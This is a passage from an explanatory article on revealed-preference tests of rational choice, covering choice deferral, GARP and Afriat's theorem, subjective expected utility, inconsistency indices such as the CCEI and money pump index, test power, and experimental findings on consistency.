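About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once, and these subjects deferred at nearly half of the menus. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2018) distinguishes three possible reasons for deferring: people may be undecided, dislike all the options, or find the menu too complex. In the headset experiments, subjects did not defer noticeably more often when menus were larger, which counts against complexity. Subjects also did not defer only to learn more. They could try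 the headsets before their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, and they deferred about as often in both.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues then tested a model in which a person chooses an option only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Her preferences are transitive but may be incomplete. This model fitted 81% of the subjects who deferred better than ordinary preference maximization did, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly.

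One subject's choices yielded a single incomplete ordering of the headsets v, w, x, y and z. The subject chose v from {v, w, y} and z from {w, y, z}, but deferred when offered {v, z} or {v, w, y, z}. On this model, the subject preferred both v and z to w and y, but could not compare v with z. The subject also preferred x to y, but could not compare x with v, w or z. If the experimenters had required a choice from {v, z}, they would have recorded a preference between two headsets that the subject had not ranked.

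## Testing spending choices under a budget

A shopper who decides how much of each good to buy is choosing from every bundle of goods she can afford, rather than from a short menu like the canteen's. An observer can work out which bundles she could afford from the prices and the amount she spent, and can then look for cycles in the preferences her purchases reveal.

### What a purchase reveals

The data for one purchase are the prices, the bundle of goods bought and the total spent. Suppose there are two goods, priced at 2 and 1 per unit, and the agent buys four units of the first and two of the second. She spends 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. Economists write the prices as p = (2, 1), the bundle as x = (4, 2) and its cost as p · x.

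At these prices she could have bought any bundle costing 10 or less, such as (5, 0), (3, 4) or (2, 4). From a single purchase, the observer can therefore compare the chosen bundle with infinitely many others, while a choice from three dishes allows two comparisons. The data don't include any money she kept, so the observer treats the amount she spent as her whole budget, an assumption that Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, call "somewhat unavoidable".

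As with menus, any purchases would pass the test without some limit on indifference. Economists assume local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that she prefers, usually one with a little more of something. If a bundle cost less than she spent, she could have afforded the bundles very close to it, including one she likes better, so she must strictly prefer what she bought to the cheaper bundle. If the bundle cost exactly what she spent, she may be indifferent between the two.

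Let xₜ be the bundle she bought in purchase t, at prices pₜ, and xₛ the bundle she bought in purchase s.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ cost no more than she spent in purchase t: pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ.
- xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ cost less than that: pₜ · xₛ < pₜ · xₜ.
- xₜ is indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.

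Now suppose that prices change to (1, 2), and the agent buys (2, 4), again spending 10.

| Purchase | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| She buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) | 10 | 8 |
| She buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) | 8 | 10 |

Each bundle cost only 8 when she spent 10 on the other, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. If she really prefers (4, 2), she chose poorly at prices (1, 2), where she could have bought (4, 3) for 10. If she really prefers (2, 4), she chose poorly at prices (2, 1), where she could have bought (3, 4) for 10.

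### GARP, WARP and SARP

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain. It requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ is not strictly revealed preferred to xₜ. That is, xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ at the prices the agent faced when she bought xₛ.

GARP resembles Richter's congruence condition for menus, but under GARP a chosen bundle is revealed strictly preferred only to bundles that cost less than the agent spent. The observer sees only one chosen bundle per budget, so she cannot tell whether the agent would have accepted another at the same cost.

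The budget-data version of WARP checks only direct comparisons between two purchases. This is enough to catch the agent who bought (4, 2) and (2, 4). Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that WARP and GARP are equivalent when there are only two goods, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

With three goods, purchases can satisfy WARP but violate GARP. Suppose the canteen starts selling food by weight, and Boris buys 100 grams of one dish each day for three days. The table gives prices per 100 grams.

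| Day | Soup | Pasta | Salad | Boris buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Soup |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Pasta |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Salad |

He spends 2 each day. On day 1 he buys the soup when he could have afforded the pasta but not the salad, so he reveals only that he prefers soup to pasta. On day 2 he reveals that he prefers pasta to salad, and on day 3 that he prefers salad to soup. He never reverses a comparison between two dishes, so he satisfies WARP. But the three preferences he reveals form the same cycle as his choices from pairs, so he violates GARP.

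SARP is stricter than GARP because it forbids cycles among different bundles even when their costs are equal. For example, an agent might buy (3, 1) at prices (1, 1) and later buy (1, 3) at the same prices. Both bundles cost 4 each time, so her choices satisfy GARP, since she may be indifferent between the bundles, but they violate SARP. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that choices satisfy SARP exactly when they fit a well-behaved utility function that has a single best bundle in every budget.

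### Varian's procedure

A tester with many purchases cannot easily find every chain by eye. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases for consistency with utility maximization without assuming a particular formula for utility. The test has four steps:

1. Make a cost matrix. The entry in row t and column s is the cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t, so the diagonal entries are the amounts the agent actually spent.
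2. Make a comparison matrix of the same size. Enter 1 where bundle s cost no more than the agent spent in purchase t, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add the indirect comparisons, which mathematicians call taking the transitive closure. For each purchase k in turn, look for pairs t and s where the matrix has a 1 from t to k and a 1 from k to s, and enter a 1 from t to s.
4. Check for violations. GARP fails if the completed matrix has a 1 from t to s and bundle t cost less than the agent spent in purchase s.

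Since Boris bought 100 grams of one dish each day, his price table is also his cost matrix. Apart from the diagonal, his comparison matrix has a 1 from soup to pasta, from pasta to salad and from salad to soup. The third step combines the last two into a 1 from pasta to soup. But on day 1, when he bought soup for 2, the pasta cost only 1, so GARP fails.

For T purchases, the third step takes about T³ operations, or 125,000 for 50 purchases, which a computer does almost instantly. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) applied GARP to 154 people who each chose from 50 budgets with three goods, and only 20 of them passed. The test gives only a pass or fail, so economists also use indices such as the CCEI to measure how serious the violations are.

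### Afriat's theorem

If purchases violate GARP, no locally non-satiated preference can explain them. Afriat's theorem establishes the converse and adds that the preference can have a convenient form. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, first presented the result in a discussion paper, which a journal published in 1967. In its modern form, the theorem states that the following three conditions are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

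1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ for each purchase, with every λₜ greater than zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some continuous, monotone and concave utility function gives each purchased bundle at least as much utility as any other bundle the agent could have afforded.

Continuous means that utility does not jump when the bundle changes slightly. Monotone means that more of the goods gives more utility. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles gives at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For example, combining half of each bundle gives at least the average of their two utilities.

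The inequalities in the second condition are called the Afriat inequalities. In them, uₜ is the utility of the bundle from purchase t, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money at that purchase. The expression pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s costs than bundle t at the prices of purchase t.

The agent who bought (4, 2) and then (2, 4) could each time have bought the other bundle for 2 less. The inequalities therefore require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Since λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, each utility would have to be smaller than the other, which is impossible.

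Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, give an example with three purchases where the inequalities do have a solution. Multiplied by eight to remove the fractions, their numbers are:

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle | Spending | u | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 4 |

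The tester can use these numbers to calculate a utility for any bundle, including those the agent never bought. For each purchase, the tester subtracts the cost of the bundle bought from the cost of the new bundle, both at that purchase's prices, then multiplies the difference by λ and adds the result to u. This gives one estimate per purchase, and the new bundle's utility is the lowest of them.

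For example, (3, 1) would have cost 5 at purchase 1, which is 1 less than the agent spent, so the estimate is 6 − 1 = 5. At purchase 2, it would have cost exactly what she spent, so the estimate is 4. At purchase 3, it would have cost 2 more than she spent, so the estimate is 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. The lowest estimate is 4, so (3, 1) gets a utility of 4.

The resulting function explains every purchase. For a bundle she bought, the estimate from that purchase is u, and the Afriat inequalities guarantee that no other estimate is lower, so the bundle's utility is u. Any other bundle she could have afforded at the time cost no more than the one she bought, so the same purchase gives it an estimate of at most u. Its utility is the lowest of its estimates, so it is also at most u.

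The function also has the three properties in the theorem. Each estimate rises at a constant rate with the quantity of every good, so its graph is a sloping plane. Taking the lowest of these planes at each point gives a surface that has no jumps and always rises with more of the goods. The surface is also concave, because its slope never increases as we move in a straight line.

### Why spending data cannot refute concavity

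If a locally non-satiated preference explains a finite set of purchases, the purchases satisfy GARP, so the construction above gives a monotone and concave utility function that also explains them. A finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP therefore cannot show that an agent's utility is not monotone or not concave.

Her tastes may not have these properties, though. Suppose one customer hates to mix tea and coffee and always spends all her money on the cheaper drink. Another is happy to mix them and considers a cup of one as good as a cup of the other, so she also buys only the cheaper drink. Their purchases are the same, but only the second customer's utility function is concave. Similarly, someone who dislikes salad and someone who would enjoy a little, but never enough to pay the price, both buy none. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that the regions where tastes curve the wrong way are "shrouded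 in eternal darkness", because a consumer in a competitive market never chooses a bundle there.

According to Polisson and Renou, the result holds because only the order of the utilities matters. In their example, the numbers 12, 4 and 0 would rank the three bundles in the same order as 6, 4 and 0. But with 12, no concave function could explain purchase 2. The bundle (3, 1) is half of (4, 1) plus half of (2, 1), so concavity would give it a utility of at least 6, the average of 12 and 0. The agent could have afforded it when she bought (2, 2), which has a utility of only 4. Lowering the 12 to 6 removes the problem without changing the order. With finitely many purchases, the tester can always do this by making the gaps between utilities shrink fast enough towards the top of the ranking.

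Spending data can also rule out some other properties, such as smoothness. If someone buys the same positive quantities of two goods at two different relative prices, no smooth utility function fits, though GARP and SARP both hold. Dziewulski and colleagues show that the person's indifference curve, which joins bundles they like equally, must have a kink at the bundle they bought. Someone who always buys equal numbers of left and right gloves would have an indifference curve like this.

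Afriat's theorem also assumes that each good has a constant price per unit. With quantity discounts, an extended version of GARP still tests whether an increasing utility function can explain the choices, but passing the test no longer guarantees that a concave one can.

A further assumption is that the agent can buy any fraction of a unit. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer can buy only whole units of two goods. She buys one unit of the first at prices (3, 2), and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Both times she could have bought the other good for less, so she violates GARP. But if she likes the two equally, she has maximized her utility each time, because the 1 she would have saved could not buy anything else. If she could have spent that 1 on a divisible good, even one the observer has no record of, she would have chosen the cheaper option. Anyone applying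 GARP to goods sold only in whole units should therefore check whether the agent had any use for leftover money.

### Choice under uncertainty

The same test works when the goods are sums of money that are paid only if a particular event happens. Suppose an agent can buy money she receives only if it rains tomorrow, and money she receives only if it stays dry. The bundle (4, 2) then pays 4 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, and its cost depends on the price of money in each state of the world.

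An agent who satisfies GARP in this setting maximizes some utility function over pairs of payoffs, but she need not have a consistent opinion about the chance of rain. Subjective expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, also assumes that she assigns a probability μ(s) to each state s, that a single function u gives the utility of money in every state, and that she chooses the affordable bundle with the highest value of Σ μ(s)u(x(s)).

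Echenique and Saito found the exact condition for this theory when u is concave, which means that the agent is risk-averse. They call it the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility (SARSEU). It applies to lists of payoff pairs from the data, where each pair has a larger and a smaller payoff, possibly from different purchases or states. Each state and each purchase must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. The data satisfy the axiom if, in every such list, the product of the prices of the larger payoffs does not exceed the product of the prices of the smaller ones.

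In symbols, let x(k, s) be the payoff that the agent bought for state s in purchase k, and p(k, s) the price of one unit of money in that state. For every list of n pairs with x(kᵢ, sᵢ) > x(k′ᵢ, s′ᵢ) that meets the two counting conditions, SARSEU requires

p(k₁, s₁)/p(k′₁, s′₁) × … × p(kₙ, sₙ)/p(k′ₙ, s′ₙ) ≤ 1.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when u is smooth and the agent buys some money in every state. She then spreads her spending so that μ(s)u′(x(k, s)) = λ(k)p(k, s), where u′ is the utility of one more unit of money and λ(k) is the value of a little more to spend in purchase k. The observer knows the payoffs and prices but not μ, λ or u′. If we multiply price ratios in which each state and each purchase appears as often in the numerators as in the denominators, μ and λ cancel, and the product equals a product of ratios of u′. Since a risk-averse agent values an extra unit no more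 when she has a larger payoff, none of those ratios is greater than 1.

### Passing GARP but failing SARSEU

Echenique and Saito give an example in which an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). These choices satisfy GARP because she bought (8, 0) for 8 when she could have had (2, 2) for 4, and she could not afford (8, 0) when she bought (2, 2) for 6.

To check SARSEU, the tester pairs the payoffs of 8 and 2 for rain, and the payoffs of 2 and 0 for dry weather. Each state and each purchase appears once among the larger payoffs and once among the smaller ones. The larger payoffs had prices of 1 and 2, which multiply to 2, and the smaller ones had prices of 1 and 1, which multiply to 1. SARSEU requires that the first product be no greater than the second, so the choices violate SARSEU.

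The agent bought equal payoffs even though money in dry weather cost twice as much as money in rain. If she maximizes expected utility and u is smooth, she must think dry weather twice as likely as rain. But when the prices were equal, she put all her money on rain, which contradicts that belief. Her purchases do fit an agent who thinks both kinds of weather equally likely but does not maximize expected utility. Such an agent insures herself fully when she has little to spend and is willing to gamble when she has more.

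Other agents fail because no single probability fits their purchases. Suppose someone who also satisfies GARP buys (4, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 6) at prices (1, 2). At prices (2, 1) she spent 11, but could have swapped the payoffs and bought (3, 4) for 10. If she thought rain no more likely than dry weather, the swap would have given her a gamble at least as good and saved her money, so she must think rain more likely. At prices (1, 2) she spent 17 when (6, 5) would have cost 16, so by the same argument she must think dry weather more likely. Larry Epstein showed in 2000 that purchases of this kind rule out any single probability, whether or not the agent is risk-averse.

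This person might value money differently in different weather. For example, she may need a few pounds for a taxi if it rains but have little use for more. Theorists call this state-dependent utility, and Echenique and Saito show that a weaker condition tests for it. The condition is the same as SARSEU except that both payoffs in a pair must belong to the same state. The buyer of (4, 3) and (5, 6) satisfies it because her second purchase pays more in both states, so its payoff is always the larger one in a pair. The buyer of (2, 2) and (8, 0) fails it because each of her pairs already consisted of payoffs from a single state.

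An agent might also fail SARSEU because she likes risk, since the test assumes that u is concave. Assuming concavity does not make the test stricter for ordinary spending data, but it does here. Under expected utility, the tester can change only the scale and starting point of u, and so cannot make it concave by shrinking some gaps between utilities relative to others.

Passing SARSEU does not always distinguish subjective expected utility from rival theories either. In one rival, maxmin expected utility, the agent considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bundle by the lowest expected utility they give it. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, the two theories fit exactly the same data if the agent is risk-averse. Telling them apart requires a larger data set.

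There are too many lists of pairs to check by hand, but taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and a computer can then solve the problem efficiently as a linear programme. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran such tests on people and found that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function but not subjective expected utility. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the same test for language models and knows of no earlier study that has tried it.

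## Measuring how inconsistent the choices are, and whether the test could have detected it

A pass-or-fail test such as GARP treats someone who made one inconsistent choice in 50 purchases the same as someone who chose at random. Economists therefore measure how far choices are from passing. They also ask how often a random chooser would have passed, because passing an easy test is weak evidence of consistency.

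### Shrinking the budgets

Afriat proposed the most common measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), in 1973. The tester picks a number e between 0 and 1 and keeps only comparisons with bundles that would have cost at most that share of what the agent spent. If e is 0.9 and the agent spent 10, the chosen bundle is revealed preferred only to bundles that cost 9 or less at the same prices. In symbols, xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ at level e if pₜ · xₛ ≤ e(pₜ · xₜ), and strictly so if pₜ · xₛ < e(pₜ · xₜ).

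Lowering e removes comparisons and never adds any, so all violations of GARP eventually disappear. The CCEI is the highest value of e at which no violations remain, or more exactly the least upper bound of such values.

The agent in the earlier example spent 10 on (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and 10 on (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle cost 8 when she bought the other. At e = 0.9, the test treats the chosen bundle as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost at most 9, so each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. At e = 0.8, the limit falls to 8, which is what the other bundle cost, so neither preference is strict. She could then be indifferent between the two, and her CCEI is 0.8.

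A computer can find the CCEI quickly by binary search, as Andrews describes. It tests the choices against GARP at one efficiency level, then tries a higher level if they pass and a lower one if they fail, halving the remaining range each time. Seventeen tests locate the index to within 0.00001.

The CCEI shrinks every budget to the same share of its original size, even if only one purchase causes the inconsistency. In 1990 Varian proposed a separate share for each purchase. For the agent above, the tester can leave one budget whole and cut the other to just under 80%. The tester combines the shares into a single score, for example by averaging them, and chooses the shares that give the highest score while still removing the inconsistency. Here the average is just under 0.9.

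### Counting mistakes and pricing cycles

The Houtman–Maks score, from 1985, is the smallest number of choices that the tester must drop or change so that the rest fit a preference ordering. Boris's score is 1, because only his choice of salad over soup conflicts with the ordering x, y, z. All 18 inconsistent choice functions on three dishes, including Carla's, also score 1, so with this few menus the score only separates people who pass the test from people who fail it.

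This score doesn't require prices, so it works for menus as well as budgets. It also suits people who want a particular amount of something and no more. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for such preferences because the CCEI shrinks budgets towards a fixed starting point, which makes sense only if more is always better.

The swaps index, which Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester introduced in 2015, also measures how bad each mistake was. For a given ordering, the tester counts the available options that rank above the chosen one in each choice, then adds up the counts. The index is the smallest total across all orderings. Boris scores 1, because under the ordering x, y, z he once passed over a single better dish. Suppose that Carla, whose choices from pairs fit the same ordering, took salad from the full menu. Her Houtman–Maks score would still be 1, but her swaps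 index would be 2, because she would have passed over two better dishes at once and no other ordering gives a lower total.

Ok and Tserenjigmid object that the swaps index does not allow for indifference. If a customer likes every dish equally and picks one at random each day, the index rates her as the least rational chooser possible.

The money pump index puts a price on a cycle. Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed it in 2011. Imagine a trader who knows what the agent will buy. At prices (2, 1) he buys (2, 4) for 8, and at prices (1, 2) he buys (4, 2) for 8. He then sells her each bundle for the 10 that she was willing to pay for it. He makes 4 on her total spending of 20, so the index is 4/20, or 0.2. For a cycle of n purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next, and the last to the first, the formula is

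[p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ · (xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁ · x₁ + … + pₙ · xₙ].

If the data contain several cycles, the tester can average over them or report the largest value.

Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index, from 2016, is instead based on the cheapest set of comparisons to ignore so that no cycles remain. The cost of ignoring a comparison is the difference between what the agent spent and the price of the bundle she turned down. In the example, ignoring either comparison costs 2 and breaks the cycle, so the index is 2/20.

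Most of these measures are hard to compute for large data sets. Finding the Houtman–Maks score of 50 purchases by trying every subset would require checking more than 10¹⁵ subsets. Varian's index, the swaps index, the minimum cost index and the average money pump index also require searching many combinations. Akgün and Gerasimou compute Houtman–Maks scores for menus using constraint programming, which rules out many combinations at once by logical inference.

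### Perfect scores for inconsistent choices

Suppose the agent's second purchase is (3, 4) instead of (2, 4). At prices (1, 2) it costs 11, and she could have had (4, 2) for 8, so she strictly prefers (3, 4). But at prices (2, 1) she spent 10 on (4, 2) when (3, 4) also cost 10, so she likes (4, 2) at least as much as (3, 4), and GARP fails.

Shrinking the first budget by any amount makes (3, 4) unaffordable and removes the violation. GARP therefore holds at every e below 1, and the upper limit of those values is 1. The trader would make nothing on the first purchase and 3 on the second, so the money pump index is 3/21.

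| Measure | (4, 2), then (2, 4) | (4, 2), then (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 1 |
| Varian's index (average share kept) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Houtman–Maks score | 1 | 1 |
| Money pump index | 4/20 = 0.2 | 3/21 ≈ 0.14 |
| Minimum cost index | 2/20 = 0.1 | 0 |

Andrews notes that the money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, so inconsistent choices never get a perfect score. But a small change in what the agent buys can make the index jump. If she buys (3.01, 4) instead of (3, 4), the bundle would have cost 10.02 at the first prices, so she could not have afforded it. GARP then holds, and the index falls from about 0.14 to 0.

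Every index has at least one of these two faults. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous. An accurate index gives a perfect score exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function explains the choices, and a continuous index never jumps. In the example, an accurate index gives a perfect score to (3.01, 4), (3.001, 4) and so on as the bundle approaches (3, 4). If it were also continuous, it would have to give (3, 4) a perfect score too, which contradicts accuracy because GARP fails there.

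For the CCEI, a tester can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. Andrews proves that exact ties then have probability zero, provided each choice uses up its budget and depends only on current prices and income. A CCEI of 1 then means that GARP holds.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that a CCEI of 0.8 does not show that a consumer wastes 20% of her income, although most empirical papers interpret it that way. Wasting money means spending more than necessary to get some result. No utility function fits choices that violate GARP, so it is unclear what result the consumer could have had for less.

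One answer is that she could have bought the same bundles for less. Echenique tests this with an example, here multiplied by ten. A consumer spends 10 on (4, 8) at prices (½, 1) and 10 on (10, 0) at prices (1, ½). Her CCEI is 0.8, which on this reading should mean that she could have saved 20%. But buying both bundles at the second prices would have saved her 2 of her 20, or 10%, and buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved her 7, or 35%, which is her money pump index.

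A CCEI of 0.8 implies that there is a utility function by which the consumer could never have done better than the bundle she bought while spending less than 80% of what she spent. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret this as a consumer who has a level of utility in mind and spends more than she needs to reach it. Echenique recommends wording of this kind. The 20% is then an upper limit on the share of spending wasted in any one purchase, so it does not measure how much she lost overall.

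He also objects to ranking people by their CCEI. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 1 to spend in each of ten periods, and prices alternate between (⅓, 1) and (½, ½). Alice spends 10% of her money on the first good and 90% on the second, except in the last period, when she does the reverse. Bob spends as Alice does in odd periods, but does the reverse in every even period. Alice acts on one preference nine times out of ten and Bob only half the time, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. This is because the index depends on the worst contradiction in the data, and Alice's last purchase produces one as bad as any of Bob's. The Houtman–Maks score would distinguish them, since Alice becomes consistent after dropping one purchase, while Bob needs to drop five.

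In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper switches between two sets of tastes for four goods. The CCEI rises as the two sets move further apart, which wrongly suggests that the choices are becoming more consistent. Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem in this example. A change in the CCEI from 0.5 to 0.55 also does not necessarily reflect the same change in behaviour as one from 0.8 to 0.85, although a regression that uses the CCEI treats them as equal. Echenique suggests that economists keep measuring inconsistency, but report several indices and explain the weaknesses of each.

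### Whether the test could have failed anyone

Power is the chance that a test would reject an agent who chooses at random. Stephen Bronars introduced the standard way to measure it in 1987. The tester simulates many agents who choose at random from the budgets in the data and counts how many violate GARP.

Some budgets cannot produce a violation. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend at prices (2, 1) and later 30 at prices (1, 2). Any bundle that costs 30 at the later prices would have cost at least 15 at the earlier ones, so she could not have afforded it then. If she spends all her money, she passes the test whatever she buys. Shopping data often come close to this, because incomes change while relative prices stay much the same, so the budget lines rarely cross.

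If she has 10 to spend on both occasions, the budget lines cross where she buys equal amounts of the two goods. She violates GARP if both times she buys more of the good that is more expensive at the time, as in the purchases of (4, 2) and (2, 4). This requires spending more than two-thirds of her money on that good. If she divides her money at random, with every division equally likely, she has a 1/3 chance of doing this each time and a 1/9 chance of doing it both times. The test therefore has a power of 11%, and 89% of random choosers pass.

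The result depends on what the tester means by "random". If the agent instead picks the proportions of the two goods at random, half the time she buys more of the expensive good than of the cheap one, and the power rises to 1/4. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) criticize Bronars's method in *Are consumers rational?* because the simulated choices may look nothing like those of a real person who chooses at random. Some researchers avoid assuming a distribution by drawing the simulated choices from ones people actually made.

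A test with high power against random choice can still miss other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique describes an agent with three goods who spends 98% of her money on the second good in one period and 98% on the third in the next. In the first period, the third good costs a tenth as much as the others. Her CCEI is about 0.2 if the second good is the cheap one in the next period, but she does not violate GARP at all if the first good is. A random chooser would be equally likely to violate GARP in both designs, because they differ only in which good has which price.

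Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to combine the pass rate with the difficulty of the test. His measure, predictive success, is the share of people who pass minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. If 95% of shoppers pass the test with the two crossing budgets, where 89% of possible behaviour passes, predictive success is 95 − 89 = 6 percentage points. If 60% of canteen customers choose consistently from the four menus, where 25% of possible behaviour passes, it is 60 − 25 = 35 points. The canteen results support the theory better, although more people fail. A negative value would mean that people pass less often than random choosers would.

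Choices from menus can provide a demanding test even with few options. Akgün and Gerasimou analyse an experiment in which people chose from all 11 menus of two or more options that can be made from four. Only 24 of the 20,736 possible combinations of choices fit an ordering, so one random chooser in 864 would pass, whereas most of the subjects did.

### What people do when they face budgets

In 2001 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry tested whether consistency develops with age. Seven-year-olds, 11-year-olds and university students chose from 11 menus of bundles of crisps and fruit juice. About a quarter of the youngest children satisfied GARP, compared with more than 60% of both the 11-year-olds and the students. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* describes a later version of the procedure in which each menu had three to seven combinations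 of milk and cookies, all of them real offers.

Syngjoo Choi, Raymond Fisman, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv developed a faster method in 2007. Each of their 93 subjects saw 50 budget lines on a screen, one at a time, and clicked a point on each. The point divided tokens between two accounts, and the experimenters paid out one account, drawn at random. With 50 choices, most simulated random choosers had a CCEI below 0.90, so the researchers used 0.90 as their threshold. Most subjects scored above it. Other papers use 0.95 or 0.99. Varian suggested 0.95 but, according to Cherchye and colleagues, admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental.

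This task has become a common way to study what affects consistency. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* used it to test whether hungry people choose less consistently, and found no significant effect on the CCEI, Varian's index or the Houtman–Maks score.

In the largest of these experiments, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues took the task outside the university and gave it to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel, for whom they also had data on income, education and wealth. Each person faced 25 budget lines, drawn at random from those that met both axes at 100 tokens or fewer and at least one axis at 50 or more.

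Scores varied widely within and between social groups. Choi and colleagues found that people with high incomes or more education were more consistent than others, men more than women, and younger people more than older ones. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This estimate controlled for current income, education and family structure, and Choi and colleagues report that it changed little when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

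One explanation is that people who choose inconsistently between two accounts on a screen also manage their savings badly. The data cannot rule out that wealth gives people more practice with financial decisions, or that some ability the personality test missed improves both their choices on the screen and their handling of savings.

### Whether a person's score is stable

Consistency can be treated as a trait of a person only if the person scores similarly when they take the test again. Researchers at INSEAD and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf ran three experiments and reanalysed data from earlier ones, including choices of food and of risky payments. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the tests were only moderate to poor at telling individuals apart.

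Part of the reason may be that most people in such experiments are fairly consistent. If nearly everyone scores between 0.9 and 1, one careless click can move a person far up or down the ranking. The choice of index also matters. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* compared scores from two sets of choices by the same people:

| Measure | Correlation between the two sets |
|---|---|
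| CCEI | −0.03 |
| Money pump index | 0.02 |
| Houtman–Maks score | 0.30 |
| Minimum cost index | 0.35 |

A person's CCEI in the first set did not predict her CCEI in the second. Scores varied between people in this study, so a lack of variation was not the cause. The CCEI depends only on the most severe violation, so a single bad choice can determine it. The two measures with higher correlations are less sensitive to extreme choices, although a correlation of 0.35 is still low.

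These results suggest that a bank, for example, should not judge a customer's competence from one session of 25 choices. They do not explain away the link with wealth in the Netherlands, because random errors in a score usually weaken its measured correlation with other variables, and the Dutch scores varied more than those of a typical group of students.

### Putting the burden of proof on consistency

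Tests of GARP usually treat a consumer as rational until her choices contradict each other. The published version of *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (Cherchye and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that she chooses at random, and rejects this hypothesis only if her choices are more consistent than chance would explain.

In this test, a random consumer is one who picks the proportions of the goods without regard to prices or income. She would then have been just as likely to pick the same proportions in any other order. The tester therefore keeps the budgets as they are, shuffles the proportions among them and calculates the CCEI of each shuffled data set. If at most 5% of the shuffled data sets score at least as high as the real data, the tester rejects random choice at the 5% level.

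For the agent who bought (4, 2) and (2, 4), swapping the proportions gives (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2). These purchases satisfy GARP, so the shuffled data have a CCEI of 1, compared with 0.8 for the real data. Her choices therefore provide no evidence against randomness. In an example with nine purchases, the CCEI is 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders have a CCEI at least that high, so the tester can reject random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

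A small data set can rarely pass this test. Cherchye and colleagues simulated consumers who bought two goods and satisfied GARP at e = 0.95. At the 5% level, 2% of these consumers passed the test after six purchases, 44% after ten and all of them after twenty.

In their 2021 draft, they applied the test to an experiment on generosity, in which people made 50 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and others. They rejected random choice at the 1% level for 72% of the 76 subjects who could give to one other person and 83% of the 65 who could give to two.

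They also examined the supermarket purchases of 494 consumers from 1991 to 1993, grouped into four-week periods. Although 84% violated GARP, the median CCEI was 0.97, so more than half would pass at Varian's threshold of 0.95. But the test rejected random choice at the 1% level for only 10% of these shoppers, and at the 10% level for 40%. For most of them, the high scores reflect the budgets more than the shoppers' choices, because the same proportions in a random order often score as high.

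The other shoppers did not necessarily choose at random. Someone who always buys two units of cereal for every unit of milk may have a good reason, but shuffling her proportions changes nothing, so she can never count as consistent under this test. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences from the theory they test.

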